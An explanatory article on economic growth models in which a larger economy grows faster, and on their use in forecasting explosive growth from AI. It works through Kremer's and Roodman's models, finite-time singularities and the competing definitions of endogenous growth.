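# Growth models in which a larger economy grows faster, and their use in forecasting explosive growth from AI

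## What do these growth models say, and which terms are needed to follow them?

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes from year to year, and why. In most textbook models, growth settles to a steady rate of a few per cent a year. In a smaller family of models, growth never settles, because an economy grows faster as it gets larger. Economists built these models to explain the very long run of human history. More recently, forecasters have also used them to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to the world economy.

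Interest in these models comes from two facts that are hard to reconcile. One is that modern growth has been steady. The Stanford economist Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US output per person has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years. An earlier survey by Jones, *Growth and Ideas* (2004), shows that a trend line through the years 1870 to 1929, extended forward, comes very close to the income Americans had decades later. The Depression and the Second World War pushed the economy off this line, but it later returned.

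The other fact is that growth in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, has sped up over thousands of years. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate number of years a quantity takes to double, which is about 2,300 at 0.03%, 230 at 0.3% and 23 at 3%.

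The two facts do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different measures. GWP growth combines progress in the richest economies with catching up by poorer ones and with population growth. But this difference only partly reconciles them, because Davidson finds that growth in the leading economies also sped up in data that start in 1700 or 1800, and looks steady only from about 1900. The disagreement is therefore over which stretch of history to extend. Extending the recent one gives growth in output per person of about 2% a year in rich countries until 2100, while extending the long one gives world growth of 30% a year within a few decades. Choosing between them requires an explanation of why growth sped up and why it then stopped speeding up, which the models are meant to provide.

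### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. When the percentage rate itself rises over time, growth is superexponential. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a one-line rule that covers both cases. Leaving aside depreciation and chance events, it reads

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is output, s is a constant and B is the scale effect, the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power B. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. With B at 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate from world output since 10,000 BCE, each doubling raises the growth rate by a little under half. Any B above zero, however small, makes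 output infinite at a finite date if one takes the equation literally.

The rule describes acceleration without explaining it. For an explanation one has to look at what goes into output.

### A four-input economy

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Take an economy with capital K (machines and buildings), human capital H (skills), labour L and technology A:

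Y = A × K^(1/3) × H^(1/3) × L^(1/3)

The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more capital, with everything else unchanged, raises output by about a third of 1%. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, and doubling it again takes twice as much new capital but raises output by another 26%. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

Doubling capital, skills and labour together should double output, because it amounts to building a second copy of every factory and staffing it with identical workers. These three inputs therefore have constant returns to scale, and their exponents in the formula sum to 1. The new factories can use the same blueprints as the old ones, because any number of factories can use an idea at once, so this doubling requires no new technology. Doubling technology as well raises output to four times its original level, which means the four inputs together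 have increasing returns to scale.

In this formula, A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets per unit of its combined inputs. Economists can't observe it directly, so they measure its growth as the part of output growth that changes in inputs don't explain. That part includes more than the effect of inventions. In a rough breakdown of US growth since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, most of the rest to education, and a little to the larger share of people in work. Of that 1.3, about 0.3 comes from a better match of people to jobs and 1.0 from new ideas.

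*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, works through an example of such an economy. All four inputs start at 1 unit, so output is 1. Over a generation, reinvestment adds that output to each input, so every input rises to 2 and output to 2 × 2 = 4. In the next generation, reinvestment adds 4 to each input, which brings every input to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. The table extends the example by one generation and applies the same arithmetic to economies in which some inputs receive no reinvestment and stay at 1.

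| Inputs that receive reinvestment | Output at start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, skills, labour, technology | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 | 300%, 800%, 4,800% |
| Capital, skills, labour | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100% each time |
| Capital, skills | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 59%, 48%, 40% |

The rows differ only in which inputs grow out of output. The sum of those inputs' exponents is 2 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and two thirds in the bottom row. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1, is steady if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1.

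Steady growth in the middle row depends on a knife-edge condition, which is a requirement that a parameter take one exact value, with different long-run behaviour on either side. If land is also an input, with an exponent of 0.1, and the other three conventional inputs have exponents of 0.3 each, growth in that row falls from 87% to 81% to 76%. This happens because land is a fixed factor, meaning that nobody can make more of it. The top row is much less sensitive to this change, since doubling everything except land still multiplies output by about 3.7.

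The top row generously assumes that technology is as easy to add to as machinery. If each advance makes the next one harder, the acceleration weakens, and if the difficulty rises steeply enough, the acceleration disappears. The example also leaves out wear and tear. In Roodman's fuller model, which includes it, an economy that starts with too little can shrink.

### Which inputs a model explains

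An input is exogenous if the modeller supplies its path from outside the model, for instance by taking population from a United Nations projection, and endogenous if the model's equations determine its path. The narrower term accumulable, which Davidson takes from the growth literature, describes an input whose stock grows faster when output is higher. Capital is the standard example. Each year society invests a fraction of output in new machines and loses a fraction of the old ones, so the stock of machines grows faster when output is higher.

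A variable can be endogenous without being accumulable, and population is an example. If a model explains births by having richer parents choose smaller families, its population is endogenous, but higher output does not produce more people. This case is central to much of the argument about the twentieth century, because families in rich countries became smaller as incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition.

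Three kinds of model matter for what follows, and they differ in which inputs they leave outside.

| | Solow model | Semi-endogenous model | Fully endogenous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Responds to output | Responds to output | Responds to output |
| Technology | Grows at an outside rate | Comes from researchers, and gets harder to improve | Responds to output |
| Population | Grows at an outside rate | Grows at an outside rate | Responds to output |
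| Long-run growth | Steady, at a rate the modeller supplies | Steady only if the population keeps growing | Accelerates, for plausible parameter values |

The other two models build on Robert Solow's model from the 1950s. Accumulating capital alone runs into diminishing returns, as in the bottom row of the small economy, so lasting growth in output per person has to come from technology. The model takes the pace of technological progress as given, which, as Roodman remarks, builds in steady growth by assumption.

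Semi-endogenous models, which Jones introduced in 1995, explain technology by the work of researchers. In a common version, the new technology that appears each year is proportional to A^φ × R^λ, where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and φ captures how past discoveries affect new ones. These models assume that φ is below 1, so each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. Technology can then grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing, and in the long run that requires a growing population. The growth rate of technology settles at r × n, where n is population growth and r = λ/(1−φ) is the returns to research. The value of r is the percentage gain in technology from 1% more cumulative research effort. Jones uses a value of one third, at which population growth of 1% a year sustains growth in output per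 person of only about 0.3% a year, far below the recent 2%. On this account, most of the recent growth came from gains that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

In a fully endogenous model, population also responds to output. More output feeds more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again.

### Two meanings of "fully endogenous"

Growth theorists already used the phrase in another sense. Much of their literature uses it for models in which policy affects growth differently than in semi-endogenous models. If a government permanently doubles the share of the population that does research, growth is permanently faster in a model with φ equal to 1, the kind that Paul Romer published in 1990. In a semi-endogenous model, growth rises and then gradually returns to its old rate, but technology remains permanently above the level it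 would otherwise have reached, by 26% if r is one third. Simulations in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) follow the semi-endogenous pattern. Several permanent policy changes altered levels but not long-run growth, while faster population growth raised long-run growth permanently.

Growth can take a long time to return to its long-run rate. Jones considers an economy where technology is growing at 2% a year and the long-run rate is 1%. He calculates that growth takes about 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if ideas get harder to find as fast as they have in the US economy as a whole. It takes about two centuries if they get harder to find at the much slower rate estimated for computer chips. The two kinds of model can therefore be difficult to tell apart over a few years, or even a lifetime.

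Even growth theorists use the terms "fully endogenous" and "semi-endogenous" loosely. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls growth fully endogenous if income per person can rise forever without any growing outside factor, and semi-endogenous if it needs one. In his 2009 textbook, Daron Acemoglu instead bases the distinction on whether taxes and other policies can change the long-run growth rate. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, repeat a simpler rule based on whether φ equals 1. These tests agree in the simplest research models but not in all models. Groth mentions learning-by-doing models that are fully endogenous by the first definition, although policy cannot change their long-run growth rate. Later models, which Cozzi (2021) reviews in *Semi-Endogenous or Fully Endogenous Growth?*, tie growth to the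 share of people in research rather than their number.

Davidson and Roodman use "fully endogenous" differently, for models in which every input except fixed factors responds to output. Romer's 1990 model does not qualify because its labour force is constant, and Roodman classes it as only partially endogenous. A model in which ideas get steadily harder to find can qualify if population also responds to output, and Roodman's own worked example is such a model. A fully endogenous model in the growth theorist's sense typically produces steady growth with a constant population, while one in Davidson and Roodman's sense typically produces accelerating growth. From here on, "fully endogenous" has Davidson and Roodman's meaning.

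The central claim of these models is that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if higher output leads to more of every input except fixed factors, and doubling all those inputs more than doubles output, unless new ideas become too hard to find too quickly. AI is relevant because machines that could do all human work would be a form of labour that people could build by investing output.

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years and be almost fourteen times as large after ten. China averaged 9.5% over four decades of very rapid catch-up growth. Growth is superexponential if the growth rate itself rises over time, even if it stays low. Growth that rose from 2% to 4% over a century would be superexponential but far from explosive. Some economists use the two terms interchangeably.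 *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, calls growth explosive whenever it is superexponential, so a result about explosive growth in that sense does not by itself imply growth of 30% a year.

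## How can output become infinite in a finite time?

If an economy's growth rate equals s × Y^B, where Y is output and B is above zero, its output passes every finite level before some fixed date, called a finite-time singularity. The easiest way to derive this is to track the growth rate instead of output.

Call the growth rate g. Because B is the elasticity of g with respect to output, output growth of g a year makes the growth rate itself rise at B × g a year. With growth at 3% and B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the growth rate rises by 1.65% of its own value in a year, from 3% to about 3.05%. That looks harmless, but the higher growth rate then rises faster in its turn. In symbols,

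dg/dt = B × g²

Dividing both sides by g² shows that the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, falls by exactly B every year:

1/g = 1/g₀ − B × t

where g₀ is growth today and t is the number of years from now. A quantity that falls by the same amount every year eventually reaches zero, and when 1/g is zero, growth is infinite. This happens after

1 / (B × g₀)

years. Neither s nor the current size of the economy appears in the formula, because both matter only through today's growth rate.

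Roodman solves the law for output and gets Y = (s × B × T)^(−1/B), where T is the time left until the singularity. With B at 0.55, output becomes about 3.5 times larger and its growth rate doubles each time T halves.

### A worked example

If an economy grows at 3% today and B is 0.55, the formula gives a singularity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 61 years. The table shows the economy at each doubling. The growth rates listed are instantaneous, so compounding makes the increase over a full year somewhat larger.

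| Output, relative to today | Growth rate per year | Time the next doubling takes | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 19.2 years | 60.6 years |
| 2 | 4.4% | 13.1 years | 41.4 years |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.0 years | 28.3 years |
| 8 | 9.4% | 6.1 years | 19.3 years |
| 16 | 13.8% | 4.2 years | 13.2 years |
| 1,024 | 136% | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| About 1 million | 6,144% | 3 days | 11 days |

Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. The doubling times in years form a geometric series, 19.2 + 13.1 + 9.0 and so on, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 60.6 years. In the same way, a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, continued forever, adds up to 1.

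Growth is fairly ordinary for most of the 61 years. After four decades it is still below 9% a year, a rate that China has sustained, and it passes 30% only about six years before output becomes infinite. Almost all of the increase in output comes in the last few years, when the equation is least believable.

### Other values of B

Any positive B is enough to produce a singularity, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, but the date depends on the size of B. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derives a law for population in which the growth rate is proportional to the level, so B is 1. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and an economy growing at 3% a year would reach the singularity in 33 years. With B at 0.1 it would take 333 years, and with B at 0.01 it would take more than 3,000,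 which is too far away to affect a forecast for this century.

If B is zero, 1/g stays constant. Growth remains at 3%, and after 61 years output is about six times its starting level. Output eventually exceeds any given level but remains finite at every date.

If B is negative, 1/g rises and growth slows. With B at −0.55, growth falls from 3% to 1.5% over the same 61 years, and output becomes 3.5 times larger. Output still has no ceiling, because it keeps doubling, though each doubling takes longer than the last. A ceiling requires a different equation, such as the logistic equation that biologists use for animal populations with limited food, in which growth falls to zero as the population approaches a maximum.

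### Depreciation and the threshold for growth

So far nothing in the economy wears out. Suppose instead that it loses a fraction d of its productive capacity each year. The law becomes

growth rate = s × Y^B − d

Growth is now zero when output equals (d/s)^(1/B). An economy exactly at this level would stay there, but a slight increase in output would raise its growth rate further and lead to a singularity. After a slight decrease, output would keep shrinking and its growth rate would become more negative, so the economy would decay towards zero without reaching it.

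Output can move away from the threshold very slowly at first. Suppose d is 2% a year, B is still 0.55, and output is measured so that the threshold is 1. An economy that starts at 1.01 needs about 370 years to reach 2, and then only about another century to reach infinity. An economy that starts at 0.99 needs about 400 years to fall to a half. For several generations, people living in the two economies could not have told them apart. The same law can therefore produce long stagnation followed by a sudden take-off.

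Roodman finds the same split in a simulated economy with four inputs that all respond to output. Population starts at 1, and technology, capital and skills all start at the same, much lower value. When that value is 0.03107, depreciation keeps the economy in a poverty trap. When it is 0.03117, a third of 1% higher, the economy barely changes for a long period and then explodes around the year 1800. Roodman chose the starting value to produce that date, which he had to find by simulation because no general formula gives it in such a model. But once one input heads for infinity, the others either follow at the same moment or collapse, because each depends on the rest. As that moment approaches, the growth of each exploding input comes closer and closer to following an equation in that input alone, and depreciation stops mattering. This is the main theoretical reason for using a single equation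 to describe a whole economy.

The threshold is sharp only in a model without random shocks. When Roodman adds them to the one-variable law, either outcome becomes possible from any starting point, although the probabilities still depend heavily on the size of the economy.

Depreciation also brings the singularity closer for an economy already growing at a given rate. Suppose growth of 3% is what remains of 5% after 2% of depreciation. Doubling output raises the 5% to 7.3%, so growth after depreciation rises from 3% to 5.3%, a larger increase than if there were no depreciation. The singularity then comes after 46 years instead of 61. Observed growth and B are therefore enough to date the singularity only if depreciation is negligible.

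### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth can accelerate forever without output ever becoming infinite. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee published a model of population and technology in which, as Roodman explains, their growth rates depend on their logarithms. The solutions are double exponentials, meaning the logarithm of each quantity is built from exponential terms. They can grow faster and faster but are finite at every date.

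*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) also gets a double exponential in the one-variable version, where the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of output. Each doubling of output then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the earlier law it multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. Doubling times still shrink, but eventually only about as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of doublings so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long.

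Suppose that growth starts at 3% a year and each doubling of output adds 1.4 percentage points to the growth rate, which matches the first step of the worked example. The first three doublings then take 19, 14 and 11 years, compared with 19, 13 and 9 in the example. After 61 years, when output in the example becomes infinite, this economy is 35 times its original size and growing at about 10% a year. Its growth rate passes 30% after about 115 years.

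Two rules can therefore produce nearly the same growth over the first few doublings even if only one of them ever makes output infinite. They would be hard to tell apart using rough data on past growth, so the evidence for acceleration is always better than the evidence for a singularity. A forecast of fast growth does not depend on the singularity being real, but the date of fast growth does depend on the choice of rule, which here moves the arrival of 30% growth by about 60 years.

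A more familiar economic model gives acceleration of the same kind. Imagine an economy that produces everything with capital alone, so that Y = A × K, and that invests a fraction s of its output (s is here simply the saving rate). If technology A is fixed, capital and output both grow at the steady rate s × A, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Now let technology improve at a constant rate that the modeller supplies from outside. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) show that the growth rate of output becomes

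rate of technological progress + s × A

Since A grows exponentially, so does the second term, s × A. If technology improves by 1% a year and s × A starts at 3%, output grows by 4% a year at first, 7% after 70 years, 13% after 140 and 25% after 210. Output never becomes infinite, because higher output adds to capital but doesn't make technology improve faster.

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that writers who predict a date for a "technological singularity" often differ over which type they mean.

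### Does the prediction of infinity discredit the model?

Davidson lists the infinity among the objections to explosive growth. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a model that makes output infinite must be wrong somewhere. We cannot tell from the equation alone whether the error affects only the last days before the singularity or all the decades of rapid growth that lead up to it.

The law can fail decades before its predicted singularity, as it did for world population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of population data. Their fit had population becoming infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date Roodman takes to be a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, almost six decades before that date, and had fallen by half by 2020.

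Defenders of these models can answer that steady exponential growth also becomes implausible if one looks far enough ahead, as Roodman concedes. At 3% a year, output would be about seven trillion times larger in a thousand years. Economists use exponential models anyway, because they don't apply them to such long periods. An absurd limit is therefore not enough reason to reject a model, but it matters how soon the absurdity arrives. Roodman quotes Robert Solow's remark that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and quite another for it to do so before Christmas. The worked example is worse than steady growth because its absurd result arrives within a lifetime, inside the period that forecasters want to know about.

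The infinity comes from the use of calculus. The equations treat innovation and investment as a continuous stream of infinitely small steps, each taking effect everywhere at once, but people need time to adopt an invention or build a factory. Roodman points out that a model that moves forward in steps of fixed length can produce very large numbers but never reaches infinity. The continuous version might be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year but useless when it is 1% an hour.

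The effect of these delays depends on how long they are. If no economy could double in less than a year, the limit would not bind in the worked example until output had grown about 200-fold and growth was near 60% a year. Output would stay finite, but growth would still be explosive. If the shortest possible doubling time were 15 years, however, growth would never reach 5% a year, which is not explosive. The argument from delays shows that output can follow the law for a time and stay finite, but estimating how long requires evidence about how fast people or machines can build and invent.

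Johansen and Sornette, who come to the subject from physics, argue that singularities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", like the abrupt change when water boils. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin goes through infinitely many rotations in a finite time before it comes to rest. A real coin speeds up as the equations predict until friction and air drag take over, and then it stops abruptly. The equations therefore correctly predict that the motion is about to end, although they don't accurately describe its last moment. Kendiukhov likewise argues that the infinity is useful for dating a break in the trend.

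This interpretation explains how a law could describe the past well and still break down, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Johansen and Sornette fitted world population and economic data and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. They then treated the peak in population growth around 1970 as evidence that the transition had already begun, about 80 years early. They describe 80 years as short compared with two millennia of data, but it is a very long time for growth rates. With B at 0.55, the growth rate 80 years before the singularity is only 2.3%, so a law that stopped working at that point would never have produced explosive growth. The theory may also become impossible to refute, since both acceleration and slowdown count in its favour. It also does not determine what the new regime would be. Johansen and Sornette consider several futures, including a severe recession,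 a balance with nature in which knowledge replaces material wealth as the main goal, and, if people settle other planets, a new round of accelerating growth.

Roodman tests the objection more directly by changing how the model treats natural resources. The simulated economy described above already includes them as a fixed factor with an exponent of 0.1, which slows growth a little but does not prevent the explosion. In the altered version, resources renew at 0.1% a year, and production depletes them in proportion to output.

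This helps for a long time. While production is small, the stock of resources slowly rises, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier than before. The take-off then destroys the stock. With an exponent of 0.1, losing half of all resources lowers output by only about 7%, so the economy can keep growing while it depletes them. But depletion depends on how much the economy produces, regardless of how much is left, so the stock runs out. Output then falls to zero because the formula multiplies the inputs together.

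In Roodman's simulation, every input responds to output and growth accelerates, but output never becomes infinite. The infinities in some simple versions are therefore not a reason to dismiss all such models. The simulation is much less useful as a prediction of collapse. Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The people in the model also keep investing the same fractions of output while their resources disappear, and nobody conserves what is left or switches to a substitute. Roodman acknowledges this, and adds that fixed behaviour does little harm in a model that settles down but is a serious defect in one that diverges. The explosive version has the same defect, because nobody in it changes how much they save or invest while growth rises from 3% a year to several thousand percent.

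## Why would more output make the whole economy grow faster?

The scale effect in these models arises because any number of people can use an idea at once, which is not true of machines, land or workers. Economists call goods with this property non-rival. A skill is rival, even though it is also a kind of knowledge. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of the ability to add, which belongs to one person, who can only be in one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, but copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

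Romer works out what this means for production with an imaginary maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double the amount of storage it makes, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers but no new design. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Doubling everything, including the engineering time, therefore gives twice as many drives with one and a half times the capacity, or three times as much storage. In symbols,

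F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

where A is the non-rival input and X stands for all the rival ones. Doubling the engineering time raised the capacity of each drive by only half, so research in this example has diminishing returns. The firm as a whole still has increasing returns, because the argument only requires that a better design be worth something.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, argues that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive. Jones allows for exceptions, since patents restrict the use of some ideas and people forget others, such as how to make Roman concrete.

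Growth accelerates only if the economy has increasing returns and more output leads to more ideas. Here, more output supports a larger population, which produces more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop. Solow's economy also has increasing returns, but its growth is steady because output affects neither the pace of invention nor the number of workers.

### Kremer's model of population and technology

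Kremer turns this loop into a model with only three inputs: technology A, population p and land. Land is fixed, so he sets its quantity to 1 and it drops out of the formula for output:

Y = A × p^α

The exponent on labour is α, which leaves 1 − α for land. Dividing by population gives income per person:

y = A / p^(1−α)

With α at two thirds, doubling the population without improving technology lowers income per person by 21%, because each person has half as much land.

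Kremer then makes the assumption associated with Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. This level is usually called subsistence, but it need not be the bare minimum for survival. It is the income at which births just balance deaths. In the simplest version population adjusts immediately, so income never leaves this level, and the size of the population depends only on technology:

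p = (A / subsistence income)^(1/(1−α))

When α is two thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 26% improvement in technology supports twice as many people. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology. For other values of α, population's growth rate is technology's growth rate divided by 1 − α.

The last step concerns invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a constant percentage. Technology then grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous step gives

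population growth = g × p / (1−α)

A population twice as large has twice the growth rate. Since income per person is constant, output is proportional to population and follows the same law, with B equal to 1.

### When ideas get harder to find

So far each idea has made the next one easier to find by just enough to keep percentage gains constant, which corresponds to φ = 1. Kremer also considers the semi-endogenous rule, under which p people add g × p × A^φ to technology each year. The growth rate of technology is then

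g × p / A^(1−φ)

As technology improves, the denominator grows and slows further progress. But technology and population are still tied together by the need for food. Since A is proportional to p^(1−α), the denominator is proportional to p^((1−φ)(1−α)), and the scale effect becomes

B = 1 − (1−φ)(1−α)

If φ = 0, a given number of people adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, however advanced it already is. With α still at two thirds, technology must have risen by 26% by the time population has doubled, to support the extra people. Twice as many people then add twice as much to technology each year, but the base is 26% higher. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.26, or 1.59, which is 2 to the power two thirds. A population growing at 0.1% a year would grow at 0.16% after one doubling and 0.25% after another.

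If land matters less, B is closer to 1. Kremer considers an economy that also uses capital, where land's exponent is only 0.1. Doubling the population then requires only 7% better technology, and B is 0.9 even when φ is zero.

The returns to research, r, are 1/(1−φ) here, so B = 1 − (1−α)/r. Growth accelerates if r is larger than land's exponent, 1−α. If r is one third, the value Jones uses for the modern economy, and land's exponent is also one third, B is 0 and growth is steady. If land's exponent is 0.1 instead, B is 0.7 and growth accelerates. A value of φ that leads to steady growth in a semi-endogenous model can therefore lead to accelerating growth in Kremer's, because in his model output determines how many people there are to do research.

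Research effort may not be proportional to population either. A larger population allows more specialisation and more contact between inventors, but also more duplicated work. If population has an exponent of λ in the research rule, B becomes λ − (1−φ)(1−α). Kremer looks for values of λ and φ that fit both a B of 1 in the past and modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. If α is two thirds, the only solution is λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. This requires researchers to become more productive as their number grows, whereas in most semi-endogenous models duplication makes them less productive.

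The formula also allows an explanation in which population has no effect on invention. If λ is zero and φ is 4, technology's growth depends only on its existing level, and population follows technology, again with a B of 1. Kremer rejects this because each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War. He concedes that φ might have been around 4 for most of history and dropped below 1 recently, but finds it implausible that inventions became less useful for finding further inventions just as science became more systematic.

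### Why populous countries are not always inventive

When Kremer wrote, China and India were poor and not especially productive in research, although their large populations should have put them in the lead if more people produce more ideas. Part of Kremer's answer is that technology crosses borders, so the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a country, even after a long delay. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it could use technologies invented by at least as many people. Kremer's data cover thousands of years, which gave techniques such as making iron tools time to spread widely.

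He also allows research productivity to rise with income. A country that is crowded because its people want large families is poorer, so it may then invent less in total. With land's exponent at one third, total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. With capital in the model and land's exponent at 0.1, that chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power. Over time, however, population in the model grows because technology has improved, so neither income nor research productivity falls.

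This defence makes comparisons between modern countries a poor test of the theory, because the theory is compatible with either result. It also does not resolve the disagreement with Romer, whose model ties growth to human capital rather than the number of people. In that model, an economy with a large population but too little education may not grow at all. Kremer's simpler assumption is easier to defend for a world where farmers and craftsmen made most improvements than for one that relies on trained researchers.

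### When population cannot keep up

The assumption that population adjusts immediately cannot hold forever. If α is two thirds and technology grows 1% a year, population would have to grow 3% a year to keep income at subsistence. World population growth has never been above about 2.1% a year, so on these numbers income must start to rise once technology grows faster than 0.7% a year.

In Kremer's fuller model, population responds to income at a limited speed. When technology improves faster, population must also grow faster to hold income down, and people have more surviving children only if their income is somewhat higher. Income therefore rises slowly even during the Malthusian period, then much more quickly once technology outpaces the fastest possible population growth. Kremer also includes the demographic transition, which eventually ends the link between output and population. The simple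 law with B equal to 1 is an approximation for the period when population could keep pace with technology, and in this model it becomes less accurate as growth speeds up.

### Roodman's four-input system

Machines and education play little part in Kremer's account. Roodman puts them on the same footing as technology and population, with one equation for all four:

yearly change in an input = s × A^φ × Y − d × (the input's current stock)

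Here s is the share of output that society invests in the input, and d is the fraction of the input's stock that is lost each year. The exponent φ describes how technology affects the results of that investment, and each input has its own φ. Output is A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3, where K is capital, P is population and H is human capital. Natural resources are fixed and have the remaining exponent of 0.1.

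| Input | Exponent in production | Share of output invested (s) | Yearly loss (d) | Effect of technology on investment (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 0.3 | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 0.3 | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Human capital | 0.3 | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

Most of the investment shares are based on modern world spending. The 2.5% is roughly the share the world spends on research and development, and the 20% for population is double the share spent on health, to allow for food and other needs. The small values of φ for population and human capital represent parents' tendency to have fewer children and educate them more as technology advances. Roodman takes the direction of this effect from earlier research but chooses its size arbitrarily.

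Roodman's φ for technology is not directly comparable with Kremer's, because research is done by people in Kremer's model but uses output in Roodman's, and output is itself higher when technology is better. Roodman's −0.5 therefore corresponds to 0.5 in a model where the research input is people.

Whether such a system is fully endogenous depends on which inputs affect which. Roodman records the influences in a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each input. The number in the capital row and the population column is 0.3, because a 1% larger population raises output, and hence investment in capital, by 0.3%. An input whose row contains only zeros is exogenous, since nothing in the economy affects its growth. A model with some rows like this is partially endogenous. A model is fully endogenous if every input affects the growth of every other, directly or through other inputs.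 Mathematicians call the matrix of such a model irreducible.

This formal definition is looser than requiring every input to be accumulable, because it also counts output's harmful effects on inputs. For example, the economy is still fully endogenous in the simulation where production depletes natural resources, which are one of the inputs.

### The instability condition

Suppose the economy is at a standstill, with investment in each input just replacing what it loses. Roodman derives a condition under which this balance is unstable, so that a small disturbance can grow instead of fading. In his example the effects of technology on population and human capital cancel out, and for φ below 1 the condition reduces to

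0.9 + 1/(1−φ) > 1

where φ is now the value for technology alone. The 0.9 is the sum of the exponents on capital, population and human capital. The other term is r, the returns to research, with research effort measured by spending. As in Kremer's model, r has to exceed the exponent of the fixed factor, here 0.1. With φ at −0.5, r is 0.67 and the left side is 1.57, comfortably above 1. The left side falls to exactly 1 when φ is −9.

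The threshold is so low because technology has to improve by only about 7% for output to double. Doubling capital, population and human capital without adding natural resources leaves output about 7% short of double, and better technology makes up the difference. At a φ of −9, each 7% improvement would halve the percentage gain in technology from a given research budget, exactly offsetting the doubling of the budget. At a φ of −0.5, it would reduce that gain by only 10%.

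When φ is above −9, an economy that starts on the favourable side of the balance explodes, and one that starts on the other side shrinks. When φ is below −9, the economy settles at a constant size. Steady growth requires φ to be exactly −9. A Solow economy can grow steadily without this condition because its technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model.

Roodman points out that even a pessimistic reading of US research data gives a φ of about −3, well above the threshold. But the threshold depends on the example's other assumptions. If the fixed factor had an exponent of one third, as land might in a farming economy, the threshold would be −2. If population stopped responding to output and nothing else changed, it would be about −1.6. In either case, an economy with a φ of −3 would not explode. The claim that growth can accelerate despite steeply diminishing returns to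 research therefore depends on fixed resources mattering little and on population still growing with output.

### Two nearly identical economies

The unstable balance explains why Roodman's two simulated economies diverge. The economy that starts with technology, capital and human capital each at 0.03117 grows explosively, while the one that starts with them at 0.03107 falls into a poverty trap. Population starts much higher than the other inputs, to represent an early society with many people and few tools. The simulation follows each economy through 100 million ten-minute steps.

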